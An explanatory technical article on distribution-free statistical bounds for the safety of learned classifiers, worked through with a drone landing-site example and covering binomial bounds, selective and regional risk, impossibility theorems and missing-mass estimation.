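# Distribution-free probabilistic guarantees for the safety of learned classifiers outside tested regions

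## Classifiers, test samples and what a guarantee says

A binary classifier sorts inputs into two classes. In safety work these are usually "safe" and "unsafe", and a machine acts only on inputs classified as safe. Engineers can test the classifier on only finitely many cases, and in use it receives inputs that nobody tested. A distribution-free probabilistic guarantee is an upper bound on the probability of an unsafe outcome among those future inputs. The bound holds for any probability distribution of inputs and labels, provided that the test cases are drawn independently from the same distribution as the future ones. Its basic form is a confidence interval that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Researchers in machine learning and control engineering have since extended it.

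Most classifiers compute a numerical score and compare it with a threshold. Here, a higher score means a safer-looking input. The classifier accepts inputs that score above the threshold and rejects the rest, so raising the threshold shrinks the set of accepted inputs. *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2023) shows that any classifier that decides by the sign of a function fits this pattern, because adding an adjustable constant to the function moves the boundary. At any threshold, the classifier can wrongly reject a safe input, which wastes time or money, or accept an unsafe one, which is the harm the guarantee has to bound and counts as a failure in a test.

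Suppose a company wants its delivery drones to choose their own landing sites. A classifier takes sensor data about a proposed site and accepts or rejects it. To test the classifier, the company draws 3,000 sites at random from those its drones will encounter, and surveyors determine which are safe. The classifier accepts 1,200 of the sites, all of which the surveyors found to be safe. The company wants to know what it can claim about the next site, which will almost certainly differ from all 3,000.

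### Inputs that nobody tested

A classifier that makes no errors on the tested cases may still make errors between and beyond them. Engineers met this problem in car restraint systems, the airbags and belt pretensioners that fire in a crash. Nusser, Otte and colleagues explain in *Learning Verifiable Ensembles for Classification Problems with High Safety Requirements* that in a front crash the system has to trigger the airbag within 15 to 30 milliseconds, and that nobody can correct a wrong decision because an airbag fires only once.

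Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann illustrate the danger of a learned decision rule in *Interpretable Ensembles of Local Models for Safety-Related Applications*. They plot the output of a support vector machine, a classifier that fits a boundary between two classes of examples. It performs acceptably on the given data, but its decision "changes arbitrarily" in a region that contains no data. An engineer can spot such a change on a plot when there are two input variables, but nobody can when there are many, and most of the input space then contains no data. Nusser and colleagues therefore think that statistical risk estimates are often inadequate in real applications. They prefer to combine small models, each using so few variables that a domain expert can inspect it visually.

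A test sample gives no information about a particular region where it has no points, but it can still support a bound on the overall probability of harm. A large random sample is unlikely to miss a region where the classifier wrongly accepts inputs unless future inputs also seldom fall there. If 1 in 100 proposed sites lies in such a region, the chance that 3,000 random sites all miss it is below one in a trillion. The chance is about 5% if the proportion is 1 in 1,000, and 74% if it is 1 in 10,000, so a flaw that rare would probably stay hidden. The bounds below make this reasoning exact.

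### Random draws and two probabilities

The guarantee depends on how the company picked its sites. An i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") sample consists of cases drawn independently from the same fixed distribution as future cases. Independence fails if the company surveys 100 sites in each of 30 neighbourhoods, because sites on the same street share trees and power lines. The 3,000 cases then carry less information than 3,000 independent draws. The sample and future cases come from different distributions if engineers choose the sites that are easiest to reach, or if the drones later move to a different city.

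Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, says that the only unverifiable assumption in the theory is that samples are drawn independently, and he advises users to judge it carefully in each application. For a classifier that predicts rain, for example, he regards independence as a reasonable approximation only for days that are far apart, because the weather on successive days is related.

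Even a perfectly random sample can mislead, since 3,000 draws may happen to miss the bad sites. For this reason the guarantee needs two numbers:

- The risk level ε is the largest probability of an unsafe outcome that the guarantee allows. It concerns future inputs.
- The confidence 1 − δ is the probability, over the draw of the sample, that the stated bound is true. So δ is the allowance for bad luck in the sample.

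Carlevaro and colleagues call this a two-level framework of probability. Computer scientists call the same structure "probably approximately correct", a term from Leslie Valiant's 1984 work. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that "probably" refers to the confidence and "approximately correct" to the violations that the guarantee allows.

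A 95% confidence level means that the method gives a true bound for at least 95% of samples, not that a particular classifier has a 95% chance of being good enough. The classifier's true risk is fixed but unknown, and only the sample is random. If 100 companies each had a classifier whose true risk was just above the bound that a test with no errors would support, about five of them would see no errors by luck and publish a false bound.

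### The bound for a clean record

Let p be the true risk, the probability that a new site is both unsafe and accepted. Each test then produces a failure with probability p. Because the draws are independent, the probability of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p exceeds ε, this probability is at most (1 − ε)^n.

Now choose ε so that (1 − ε)^n equals δ, which gives

ε = 1 − δ^(1/n).

The company's rule is to state that the risk is at most this ε if all n tests are clean. It makes a false statement only if the true risk is higher than ε and all n tests are still clean, which happens with probability at most δ.

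For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, so the bound is close to ln(1/δ)/n. Langford proves that this simpler expression is never smaller than the exact one, so it is also a valid bound. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) gives the exact value as 1 − exp(−ln(1/δ)/n), which equals 1 − δ^(1/n). At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is 2.996, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the "rule of three", and Painsky (2022) derives it the same way in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*.

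Doctors use the rule too. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients, so that they don't take a complication rate of zero to mean there is no risk.

For the drones, 3,000 clean tests give an upper bound on the risk of 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.10%, at 95% confidence. This risk is a share of all proposed sites, but the risk among accepted sites alone needs a separate calculation. A company that tolerates a 1% risk would need only 299 clean tests, because 0.99^298 is slightly above 0.05 and 0.99^299 is below it.

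Raising the confidence takes fewer extra tests than lowering the risk bound. Halving ε takes about twice as many tests, and a bound of one in a million at 95% confidence takes about three million clean ones. By contrast, the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. If the company insisted on a δ of one in a billion instead of one in 20, its 3,000 clean tests would still support a bound of 0.69%, about seven times the original figure. A sample can also be too small to establish a claim, whatever the results. Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, a guide for statisticians at the US Army Research Laboratory, works through a case with a target risk of 3% and 99% confidence. The claim requires at least 152 tests, so 100 cannot establish it even if they all succeed.

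The coin-toss argument also assumes that the classifier stays fixed during testing. Langford describes the procedure as a game between a learner and a sceptical verifier, in which the learner must commit to a classifier before knowing the test examples. If the company finds an unsafe accepted site, raises the threshold until the classifier rejects it, and then reports a clean record on the same 3,000 sites, the formula no longer applies, because the company used those sites to choose the threshold.

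### When some tests fail

A test campaign with a few failures still supports a bound, though a weaker one. The probability of at most k failures in n tests, when each fails with probability ε, is the binomial tail

B(k; n, ε) = Σ C(n, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(n − i), with i running from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. With k = 0 only the term (1 − ε)^n remains. The upper bound on the risk is the largest ε for which B(k; n, ε) is still at least δ. Any higher risk would make so few failures too improbable. In general no closed formula exists, but the tail falls steadily as ε rises. A computer can therefore find the answer by repeatedly halving an interval, as Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) note in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*.

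At 95% confidence the numbers come out as follows:

| Failures observed | Tests needed for a 1% bound | Bound from 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.21% |

The company has to set the number of tests beforehand. Suppose it plans 299 tests, finds one failure, continues to 473 and claims the 1% bound if it finds no second failure. This gives it two chances to pass, so a classifier with a true risk of 1% would pass about 7.6% of the time, more than the 5% the company advertises.

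It is just as easy to swap the two probabilities, reliability and confidence. Collins describes a client who wants 95% reliability with 90% confidence, and says this takes 29 tests with no failures or 46 with one. Those figures are for 90% reliability with 95% confidence. The client's requirement takes 45 tests with no failures or 77 with one.

Cruder formulas can give a bound much looser than the sample supports or, worse, one that is too low. A common approximation adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed failure rate. For 3,000 tests without a failure it gives 2.2%, about 22 times the exact bound. The textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus two standard deviations, can understate the risk. With no failures the observed variance is zero, so the interval shrinks to a point and the classifier appears to carry no risk. Langford objects to the interval for this reason and recommends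 the binomial calculation, which computers have made easy.

### What "distribution-free" covers

The derivation used the distribution of landing sites only through the number p. It did not depend on whether the sensor readings follow a bell curve, how many variables they contain, whether a site close to a safe one tends to be safe, or how the classifier works internally. Langford therefore states his theorem for all distributions and all classifiers. This generality is very useful in practice, because nobody knows the distribution of landing sites, and any formula for it would be a guess.

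The bound still depends on the sampling assumption, and it also requires the surveyors to label the sites correctly. If they overlook a power line, both the failure count and the bound are wrong. Because the bound averages over all future sites, failures can be concentrated in one type of site. A classifier that accepted every frozen pond would be consistent with the 0.10% figure as long as frozen ponds made up less than 0.10% of proposed sites, but the average would understate the risk to customers who live beside one.

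Formal verification aims to prove that a system meets its specification for every input in a chosen set. Samari and colleagues point out that it has typically required an accurate mathematical model of the system. The binomial bound needs only labelled random draws, but it allows failures on up to a share ε of future inputs and does not identify those inputs.

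## Which probability of harm can be bounded

The 0.10% bound is on the average risk across all the sites that customers propose, including those the classifier rejects. A customer whose site the classifier has accepted may care more about the risk among accepted sites, among sites of the same kind, or at that one address. The same 3,000 clean tests tightly bound some of these probabilities but give no useful bound on others.

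| Target | Probability to bound | Bound for the drones at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Joint risk | P(accepted and unsafe) | 0.10% |
| Selective risk | P(unsafe, given accepted) | 0.25% |
| Regional risk | P(accepted and unsafe, given that the site lies in region R) | 5% if R contains 2% of sites, 99.8% if it contains 0.1% |
| Pointwise risk | P(accepted and unsafe, given that the site is x) | No useful bound at a site nobody has tested |

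The table lists the guarantees from weakest to strongest. If the risk is at most 1% at every site, it is at most 1% in every region, because a region's risk is an average over its sites. The accepted sites form a region, so the selective risk is also at most 1%, and the joint risk is no larger. It is hard to go the other way and bound the risk at one site from an overall risk.

### Risk among accepted sites

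Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, study classifiers that may decline to answer. For the drones, their definition of selective risk becomes

P(unsafe | accepted) = P(accepted and unsafe) / P(accepted).

The company doesn't know the denominator, but it doesn't need to estimate it. Given that 1,200 test sites were accepted, those sites are independent draws from the distribution of accepted sites. The formula for a clean record therefore applies with n = 1,200, leaving out the 1,800 rejected sites, and gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/1200), or 0.25%.

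The two risks can differ widely. Suppose the classifier had accepted only 30 of the 3,000 sites, all of them safe. The bound on the joint risk would still be 0.10%, but the bound on the selective risk would be 9.5%. A manufacturer could advertise the lower figure for a classifier that rejects nearly every site, even though there is little evidence that the sites it accepts are safe.

### Choosing the threshold from the same data

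Both figures assume that the company fixed the threshold before the tests. The company might instead use a calibration set (labelled cases kept out of training) to find the lowest threshold that keeps the selective risk below a target, because a lower threshold lets the drones land at more sites.

Selective risk is awkward to calibrate because a higher threshold can increase it. Suppose only one of the 1,200 accepted sites is unsafe, and it has a very high score. Raising the threshold might remove 200 safe sites and leave the unsafe one, so the failure rate among accepted sites would rise from 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 1,000. The joint risk, by contrast, never increases as the threshold rises.

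Geifman and El-Yaniv's "selection with guaranteed risk" algorithm sorts the calibration cases by score and starts with a threshold in the middle. It computes the binomial bound on the selective risk from the cases accepted at that threshold. If the bound is below the target, the algorithm tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one, halving the remaining range each time. With 3,000 cases this takes 12 steps, and each bound gets a twelfth of δ. The chance that any bound is false is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it stays within δ. At this stricter level, no errors on 1,200 accepted sites gives a bound of 0.46%. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) restates the guarantee for automatic data labelling.

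The published proof is only a sketch, and it has a gap. It applies the binomial bound to each threshold as if that threshold were fixed beforehand, but the search uses the labels to choose its later thresholds. A safer procedure is to list the candidate thresholds before seeing the calibration data and divide δ among them. The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates. Even 3,000 candidates raise it only to 0.91% for 1,200 clean acceptances.

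The company can also avoid dividing δ by testing the listed thresholds in order, from strictest to loosest, each at the full δ. It stops at the first threshold whose bound exceeds the target and uses the last one that passed. The chosen threshold's true risk can exceed the target only if the first threshold on the list with too high a true risk passed its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

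The 2017 paper also reports an experimental guarantee that is stronger than its data allowed. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv report a guaranteed error of 0.99% at δ = 0.001 while the classifier answers for 78% of the images. The classifier accepted 78% of about 5,000 calibration images with an error rate of 0.79%, or roughly 31 errors in 3,900 images. With these counts, their equation gives a bound of about 1.3%, or 1.5% after dividing δ among the 13 steps. The classifier still performed well on separate test images, with an error of 0.92%.

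*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) instead bounds the selective risk using how far the chosen threshold moves when one case is removed from the data. Let K be the largest such move, counted in positions in the ranking of scores. For a target α, the selective risk exceeds α by at most 2·max(α, 1 − α)·E[K]/(n + 1), where E[K] is the average of K. With a 1% target, 3,000 cases and an average K of 5, the excess is at most 0.33 percentage points.

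That formula appears to omit a step. The proof bounds an excess averaged over all inputs, so the excess among accepted inputs should be larger by a factor of 1/P(accepted). If the drones accept 40% of sites, 0.33 points becomes 0.82. The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets, with no stated confidence for the set the company drew. The company would also have to estimate E[K], for example by resampling its data.

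### Separate limits for safe and unsafe cases

Selective risk depends partly on how common unsafe sites are, so a company may prefer to set separate limits on the share of unsafe sites its classifier accepts and the share of safe sites it rejects. A classifier that must always answer may be unable to meet both limits, but one that is allowed to abstain can refer difficult sites to a person.

*Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) analyses this arrangement. Its method learns one region that contains nearly all safe inputs and another that contains nearly all unsafe ones, and it abstains where the two overlap. Suppose the drones accept at most 5% of unsafe sites, and a tenth of all proposed sites are unsafe. The joint risk, which is the probability that a proposed site is both unsafe and accepted, is then at most 0.5%. If the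 drones accept 40% of all proposed sites, the selective risk, which is the probability that an accepted site is unsafe, is at most 1.25%.

Kalan and colleagues measure how much more often a learned rule abstains than the best rule of the same type. Without assumptions about the distribution, the worst-case excess is of order √(d/n), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the rules, the largest number of points that they can divide into two groups in every possible way. Halving the worst-case excess therefore takes about four times as much data.

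A rule without randomness must also be allowed to exceed its error limits slightly. Kalan and colleagues construct a case in which a rule exactly at the limits never abstains, while every rule strictly below them always abstains. A rule that sometimes enlarges its abstention region at random can meet the limits on average over its random choices, without this allowance.

### Risk inside a region

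Let R be a region of the input space, such as all rooftops, and let p now be the probability that a new site falls in it. The unsafe accepted sites in R are some of the unsafe accepted sites overall, so their probability is at most the joint risk, which is at most ε. Dividing by p gives

P(accepted and unsafe | site in R) = P(accepted, unsafe and in R) / p ≤ ε/p.

If rooftops make up 2% of proposed sites, the risk on rooftops is at most 0.10%/2%, or 5%. If frozen ponds make up 0.1%, the bound is 99.8%, which gives almost no information.

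The inequality follows from the joint bound by arithmetic alone, so whenever the joint bound is true, the inequality holds for every region at once, with no further loss of confidence. The company can therefore choose R after seeing the data, for example because a customer asks about rooftops. However, it needs a separate estimate to know that R has probability at least p.

If the company names the region in advance, it can also use the tests there directly. About 60 of its 3,000 test sites would be rooftops, and 60 tests without a failure give a bound of 4.9%, barely better than the 5% from ε/p. Direct testing helps more when the classifier fails elsewhere. If it failed at 30 of the 3,000 sites, none of them rooftops, the joint bound would be about 1.35% and ε/p for rooftops would be about two-thirds, but the 60 rooftop tests would still give a bound of 4.9%.

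Such differences between regions occur in practice. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, calibrated a spam filter to a 5% error rate, counting an error whenever the filter ruled out the correct label. Over eight random splits of 4,601 messages, the average error was 5.8%, but it was 6.7% for messages with few dollar signs and 2.9% for those with many. It was also higher for spam (9.1%) than for ordinary email (3.6%). When Vovk calibrated the two classes separately, both rates were about 5.1%.

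### Regions too rare to sample

No other method could give a useful bound on the probability of harm for frozen ponds either. Two worlds could have the same distribution of sites and the same labels, except that every frozen pond is safe to land on in the first and unsafe in the second. The classifier accepts every pond. If the 3,000 test sites include no pond, the data are identical in both worlds, so any method gives the same bound. In the second world, the probability of harm on a pond is 100%, so any bound below that is false.

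If ponds make up 1 in 10,000 sites, the sample misses them all 74% of the time, as calculated earlier. A method that reported a bound below 100% whenever it had seen no pond would be wrong that often, although its stated confidence allows errors only 5% of the time. The probability of missing the region is 5% when p equals ε and rises as p shrinks. The bound ε/p reaches 100% at the same point, so it becomes uninformative for regions small enough that samples miss them more than 5% of the time.

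A similar calculation applies to larger regions. Suppose a share q of the sites in R are unsafe and the classifier makes no errors elsewhere. All n tests are then clean with probability (1 − pq)^n, which exceeds 5% whenever q is below ε/p. If the company wants a single upper bound on q that it can quote after any clean test campaign, that bound can't be below ε/p.

### Risk at a single site

Detailed sensor readings almost never repeat exactly, so a single site is a region with practically zero probability. Several theorems show that no useful distribution-free guarantee exists for such a region. They concern prediction sets, in which a method outputs a set of labels instead of a single one. The set should contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α.

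For a yes/no classifier, any acceptance rule can be turned into prediction sets by giving accepted sites the set {safe} and rejected sites the set {safe, unsafe}. The set then misses the true label exactly when the rule accepts an unsafe site. Conversely, prediction sets can be turned into an acceptance rule by letting a drone land only where the set excludes "unsafe". Whenever the drone lands on an unsafe site, the set has missed the true label, so the joint risk is at most α.

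Vovk considers methods that learn from a sample and keep the probability of error at or below α at almost every input, whatever the distribution. He proves that such a method must include each possible label in its prediction set with probability at least 1 − α at almost every input whose own probability is zero. Accepting a site means excluding the label "unsafe", so the method can accept a given new site for at most a share α of possible samples. At α = 0.1%, it would accept even an obviously safe site with probability at most 1 in 1,000. A rule that ignored the sensors and accepted sites at random with that probability would also satisfy the guarantee.

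Vovk's proof uses the two-worlds argument. Suppose a method accepts sites in some region more often than α allows. We can shrink the region until a sample would almost never contain a site from it, and then make every site there unsafe. The samples look almost the same as before, so the method accepts sites there about as often, but now every acceptance is a failure, which contradicts the guarantee. The theorem makes an exception for inputs that recur exactly. For example, if the drones used the same 50 landing pads every day, the company could test each pad many times.

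*Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proves the corresponding result for numerical labels, where a pointwise guarantee forces the prediction sets to be infinitely long. With only two labels a set can't be infinitely long, so the yes/no case needs Vovk's version. Lei and Wasserman also show how an average can mislead about unusual inputs. For two independent, normally distributed quantities, the smallest set that covers 90% of cases is a disc. If one quantity is used to predict the other, the disc covers too much near the centre and too little at the edges, where inputs are rare.

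A more modest aim is to estimate the probability that a given site is unsafe. This probability can lie between 0 and 1 when labels are noisy, for instance because a site is safe only while nobody is walking across it. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves that distribution-free confidence intervals for this probability can't become precise, even if they only need to be right on average over sites. Because each site appears in the data at most once, the company can't tell whether every site is unsafe 1% of the time or 1% of sites are always unsafe, and its intervals must allow for both. By Barber's formula, if every site has a 1% chance of being unsafe, 95% intervals are on average at least 10 percentage points wide, however many sites the company surveys.

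### Guarantees for many regions at once

A compromise between bounding the overall risk and bounding the risk at one site is to require a risk of at most α in every region of probability at least p. By the ε/p inequality, keeping the overall risk at or below αp is one way to meet this requirement. The overall limit is then much stricter than the regional one. For example, a 5% limit in every region that holds at least a tenth of the inputs requires an overall risk of at most 0.5%.

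Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) prove in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that, when no single input has positive probability, no method with this guarantee can output intervals much shorter, on average, than the shortest ones that meet the stricter overall limit. A method can shorten the average only by occasionally giving an empty answer at random.

The reason is easiest to see when each site is either always safe or always unsafe. If the joint risk exceeds αp, we can group the sites where the classifier fails, adding others if necessary until the group has probability p. The risk in that region is above α. With noisy labels, the failures are scattered by chance, and there may be no such region. But because each site appears only once, we can't tell from the data which case applies, so the method has to be valid in both. Barber and colleagues state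 their theorem for numerical labels, but the lemma behind it uses no property of numbers, so this part of the argument also covers the labels "safe" and "unsafe".

The region that causes the problem in this argument is an arbitrary scatter of failures, which no customer would ask about. Guarantees are possible for regions chosen more simply. Lei and Wasserman divide the inputs into fixed parts and require the guarantee in each part, which is achievable because each part receives repeated observations. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) describes a method by Gibbs and colleagues that limits the risk in every group on a finite list, even when the groups overlap.

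Suppose the company divides its sites into ten equally common types, with 300 clean tests of each. Dividing δ by ten gives a bound of 1.75% for every type, while ε/p gives a tighter bound of 1.0%. The separate tests become more useful when failures are concentrated in a few types.

Barber and colleagues also consider balls, which consist of all inputs within some distance of a centre. For a new input, their method calculates how wide the prediction interval must be in each ball that contains the input and enough calibration cases, then uses the widest. The guarantee holds for any collection of regions, but the predictions are useful only if the collection is simple enough, as measured by its VC dimension. For balls in d variables, this dimension is d + 1. They prove that the intervals are close to the best of their kind if the VC dimension is below a constant times pn/(ln n)².

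With p = 2% and n = 3,000, that expression is about 0.9, which is below 3, the dimension of balls in just two variables. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so it gives the company little reason to expect useful results from 3,000 sites. With p = 10% and 100,000 sites, the expression is about 75, which is more promising for a classifier with a few inputs. Barber and colleagues leave open how to compute the method efficiently.

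### Limiting how many sites are risky

A guarantee that the joint risk is at most ε also limits the share of high-risk sites, though it doesn't identify them. If the sites with a pointwise risk above ε/p had a total probability of p or more, the joint risk would exceed ε, so their share must be less than p. For the drones, fewer than 2% of sites have a risk above 5%, and fewer than 10% have a risk above 1%.

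*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) proves this form of the inequality for prediction sets. The inequality is consistent with the impossibility theorems because it becomes uninformative as the permitted share of exceptions approaches zero.

Colombo also derives a tighter bound for cases where the risk varies little between inputs. With a 5% target, the basic inequality implies only that at least 90% of inputs have a risk of 50% or less. In experiments on four datasets with that target, the estimated variance of the coverage was between 0.007 and 0.015. A variance of 0.007 would lower the 50% limit to about 30%, before any allowance for estimation error. However, estimating the variance requires an estimate of the pointwise risk with a known maximum error. By Barber's theorem, such an estimate cannot be precise for noisy labels without assumptions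 about the distribution.

Lee and Ren limit the average of the squared risk, which gives more weight to high-risk inputs. If the root-mean-square risk is at most 1%, at most 4% of inputs can have a risk above 5%. A limit of 1% on the ordinary average would allow up to 20%. To obtain an exact guarantee without assumptions about the distribution, they apply the limit to a relaxed form of the pointwise risk, such as its average over a neighbourhood of the input. A dangerous input surrounded by safe ones can therefore go undetected.

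## How much of the input distribution lies outside the tested region

The ε/p inequality holds for any region, including the set of sites unlike any of the 3,000 the company tested. To use it there, the company must know the probability that a future site falls in that region, which statisticians call the missing mass. Estimating it takes no safety labels, because it depends only on where the inputs lie.

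### Kinds of input

Missing mass is easiest to estimate when inputs come in distinct kinds, such as species or words. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised the standard estimate (*When To Stop Fuzzing*, in The Fuzzing Book). Suppose the surveyors sort sites by surface, slope and nearest obstacle, and 45 of the 3,000 are the only ones of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the share of such sites, 45/3,000 or 1.5%.

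To see why this works, suppose we draw one more site, making 3,001. That site is of a new kind exactly when it is a singleton in the enlarged sample. Since all the draws are alike, it is as likely to be a singleton as any other site. The expected missing mass after 3,000 draws therefore equals the expected share of singletons among 3,001. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2017) traces this identity to Good and Turing. Using the share among 3,000 instead makes the estimate slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n, or 0.03 percentage points here, according to a formula in Berend and Kontorovich's *The Missing Mass Problem* (2018).

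The missing mass of a particular sample can differ from its expected value. For 3,000 draws from any distribution, an inequality that Berend and Kontorovich quote limits the difference to 3.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. Ben-Hamou and colleagues prove a tighter limit for samples in which few kinds repeat. If the expected number of kinds that appear at least twice in the 3,000 draws is 100, the missing mass exceeds its expected value by more than 1.3 percentage points at most 5% of the time.

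If the number of possible kinds is limited, the company can bound the expected missing mass before it draws any sites. A sample of n sites misses a kind of probability q with probability (1 − q)^n, so that kind adds q(1 − q)^n to the expected missing mass. This is at most 1/(en), where e is about 2.718, so with 300 kinds and 3,000 sites the expected missing mass is at most 3.7%. Without a limit on the number of kinds, no such bound exists. Berend and Kontorovich prove that for any sequence falling to zero, however slowly, some distribution has an expected missing mass above that sequence at every sample size.

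The missing mass may consist of many rare kinds or one fairly common one. Painsky gives an upper bound on the probability of the most common unseen kind. For 3,000 sites and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.29%, however many kinds there are. For one kind named in advance, such as frozen ponds, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.10% if the sample contains none.

Good–Turing is hard to improve on by much. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) derive an exact formula for the expected missing mass. Its first term comes from Good–Turing, and the later terms correct it using the numbers of kinds seen twice, three times and so on. Adding all the corrections removes almost all the bias but leaves the overall error about the same, because most of that error is chance variation. Lee and Böhme then ran an automated search for better ways to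 combine the counts. In tests with 200 kinds and samples of at least 200 cases, the resulting estimators beat Good–Turing in 96% of runs. Their mean squared error was about 80% of Good–Turing's, so a typical error was about a tenth smaller. However, these estimators come with no stated confidence, so they can't support a guarantee.

### Isolated sites

With detailed sensor readings, every test site would be the only one of its kind, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass would be 100%. Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, therefore replaces "of the same kind" with "within distance r". The tested region is then the set of inputs within r of at least one test site, and the missing mass M is the probability that a new site falls outside this region.

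The counterpart of the Good–Turing estimate is G, the share of test sites that lie farther than r from every other test site. In effect, each site in turn serves as the new input while the other 2,999 define the tested region. Leaving a site out shrinks the region by the part that only that site covers. These parts don't overlap, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and the region loses at most 1/n in probability on average.

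Maurer also shows, with a proof by Sourav Chatterjee, that the remaining error has a variance of at most 3/n. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance to limit how often a quantity strays far from its mean, then gives

|M − G| ≤ 1/n + √(3/(nδ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 3,000 sites at 95% confidence, the error can be as large as 14.2 percentage points. At 99.9% confidence the formula allows an error of 100 points, so it gives no information. Maurer leaves open whether a bound exists that degrades more slowly as the confidence rises.

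### New sites in order of arrival

A safety guarantee needs only an upper bound on the missing mass, and Maurer's sequential estimator gives a tighter one. List the sites in the order in which the company drew them. Then T_m is the share of the last m sites that lay farther than r from all earlier ones. Maurer's Theorem 2.2 states that, for any t > 0,

P(M − T_m > t) ≤ exp(−mt²/2)

P(M − 2T_m > t) ≤ exp(−mt/(4(e − 2))).

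Setting each right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives two upper bounds, each with confidence 1 − δ:

M ≤ T_m + √(2 ln(1/δ)/m)

M ≤ 2T_m + 4(e − 2) ln(1/δ)/m.

Suppose 30 of the last 1,500 sites were new at distance r, so T_m = 2%. At 95% confidence, the first bound is 2% + 6.3% = 8.3%, and the second, which uses 2T_m, is 4% + 0.6% = 4.6%. The second bound is tighter whenever T_m is below about 5.7%.

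The proof uses the probability that each arriving site is new. Given the earlier sites, this probability equals the current missing mass, and because the tested region only grows, it is never below the final missing mass M. T_m is the fraction of the m arrivals that were new. The arrivals' outcomes (1 if new, 0 if not) aren't independent, but the difference between each outcome and its probability averages zero given everything before it. The running sum of these differences is therefore a martingale, and the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality limits how far this sum can be from zero. The bound with 2T_m also uses the low variance of rare events, which shrinks the error term from order 1/√m to order 1/m.

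The 8.3% bound is looser than necessary. The proof uses a range of length 2 for each gap, but given the past, each gap varies over a range of length 1. Using 1 instead halves the error term and lowers the bound to 5.2%. Maurer already uses the sharper constant in a corollary that lets the company choose m after seeing the data. That corollary gives 8.1% for m = 1,500, and another m may give a lower bound.

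Otherwise the company has to fix m, r and the formula in advance. If it wants to report the lower of the theorem's two bounds, it should give each bound half of δ, which raises 4.6% to 4.7%. T_m tends to be too high because the company compares the first of the m sites with a smaller sample than it uses for the last. The average excess is at most ln(n/(n − m)), which is 69 percentage points for m = 1,500 and 11 for m = 300, but a smaller m makes the error term larger.

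### A simpler count

The binomial calculation for failed tests also works here and often gives a tighter bound. The company can use the first 1,500 sites to define a tested region and count how many of the other 1,500 fall outside it. Each of those other sites falls outside independently with the same probability. The count will be at least 30, because the company now compares each site with fewer others. If the count is 40, the bound is 3.5%. This bound also holds for the larger region around all 3,000 sites.

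Unsurveyed sites can tighten the bound further. Suppose the company draws 10,000 more sites at random, without checking whether they are safe, and 130 of them lie outside the region around its 3,000 test sites. Then, with 95% confidence, the missing mass is at most 1.5%.

### What is known about the untested part

The joint-risk bound of 0.10% and the missing-mass bound of 4.6% each hold with 95% confidence, so the company can claim both together with only 90% confidence. To claim both with 95% confidence, it can set δ to 0.025 for each, which raises the bounds to 0.12% and 4.7%.

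At most 4.7% of future sites then lie outside the tested region, and at most 0.12% of all future sites, inside or outside it, are both unsafe and accepted. These figures don't bound the risk among sites outside the region, because the ε/p inequality needs a lower bound on the probability of lying outside and 4.7% is an upper bound. If 4% of sites lie outside, at most about 3% of those are unsafe and accepted, but if 0.12% or fewer lie outside, all of them could be.

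Since 130 of the 10,000 unsurveyed sites lie outside the region, the company can also conclude that the missing mass is at least 1.1%. Together with the joint-risk bound, this limits the risk among unfamiliar sites to about 11%, with 95% confidence for the whole calculation. Surveying those 130 sites would be better still, because they are independent draws from the untested part. If the classifier accepts no unsafe site among them, the risk in the untested part is at most 2.3%.

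The company could also program its drones to reject every site outside the tested region. The joint-risk bound would still hold, because the rule only removes acceptances. The rule would reject at most 4.7% of sites. Maurer discusses the same rule as a way to detect anomalies, where the missing mass is the rate of false alarms.

### Choosing the distance and the radius

All these figures depend on how the company measures distance. It has to decide how many degrees of slope are equivalent to a metre of clearance from a power line. If it leaves a variable out, sites that differ only in that variable count as identical. If it leaves out ice, for example, a frozen pond would count as tested once the sample contained a flat car park.

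If the radius r is very small, almost every site is new and the missing mass is close to 100%. If r is large enough to include every site, the missing mass is zero, but a site then counts as tested as long as the company has run a test at any site.

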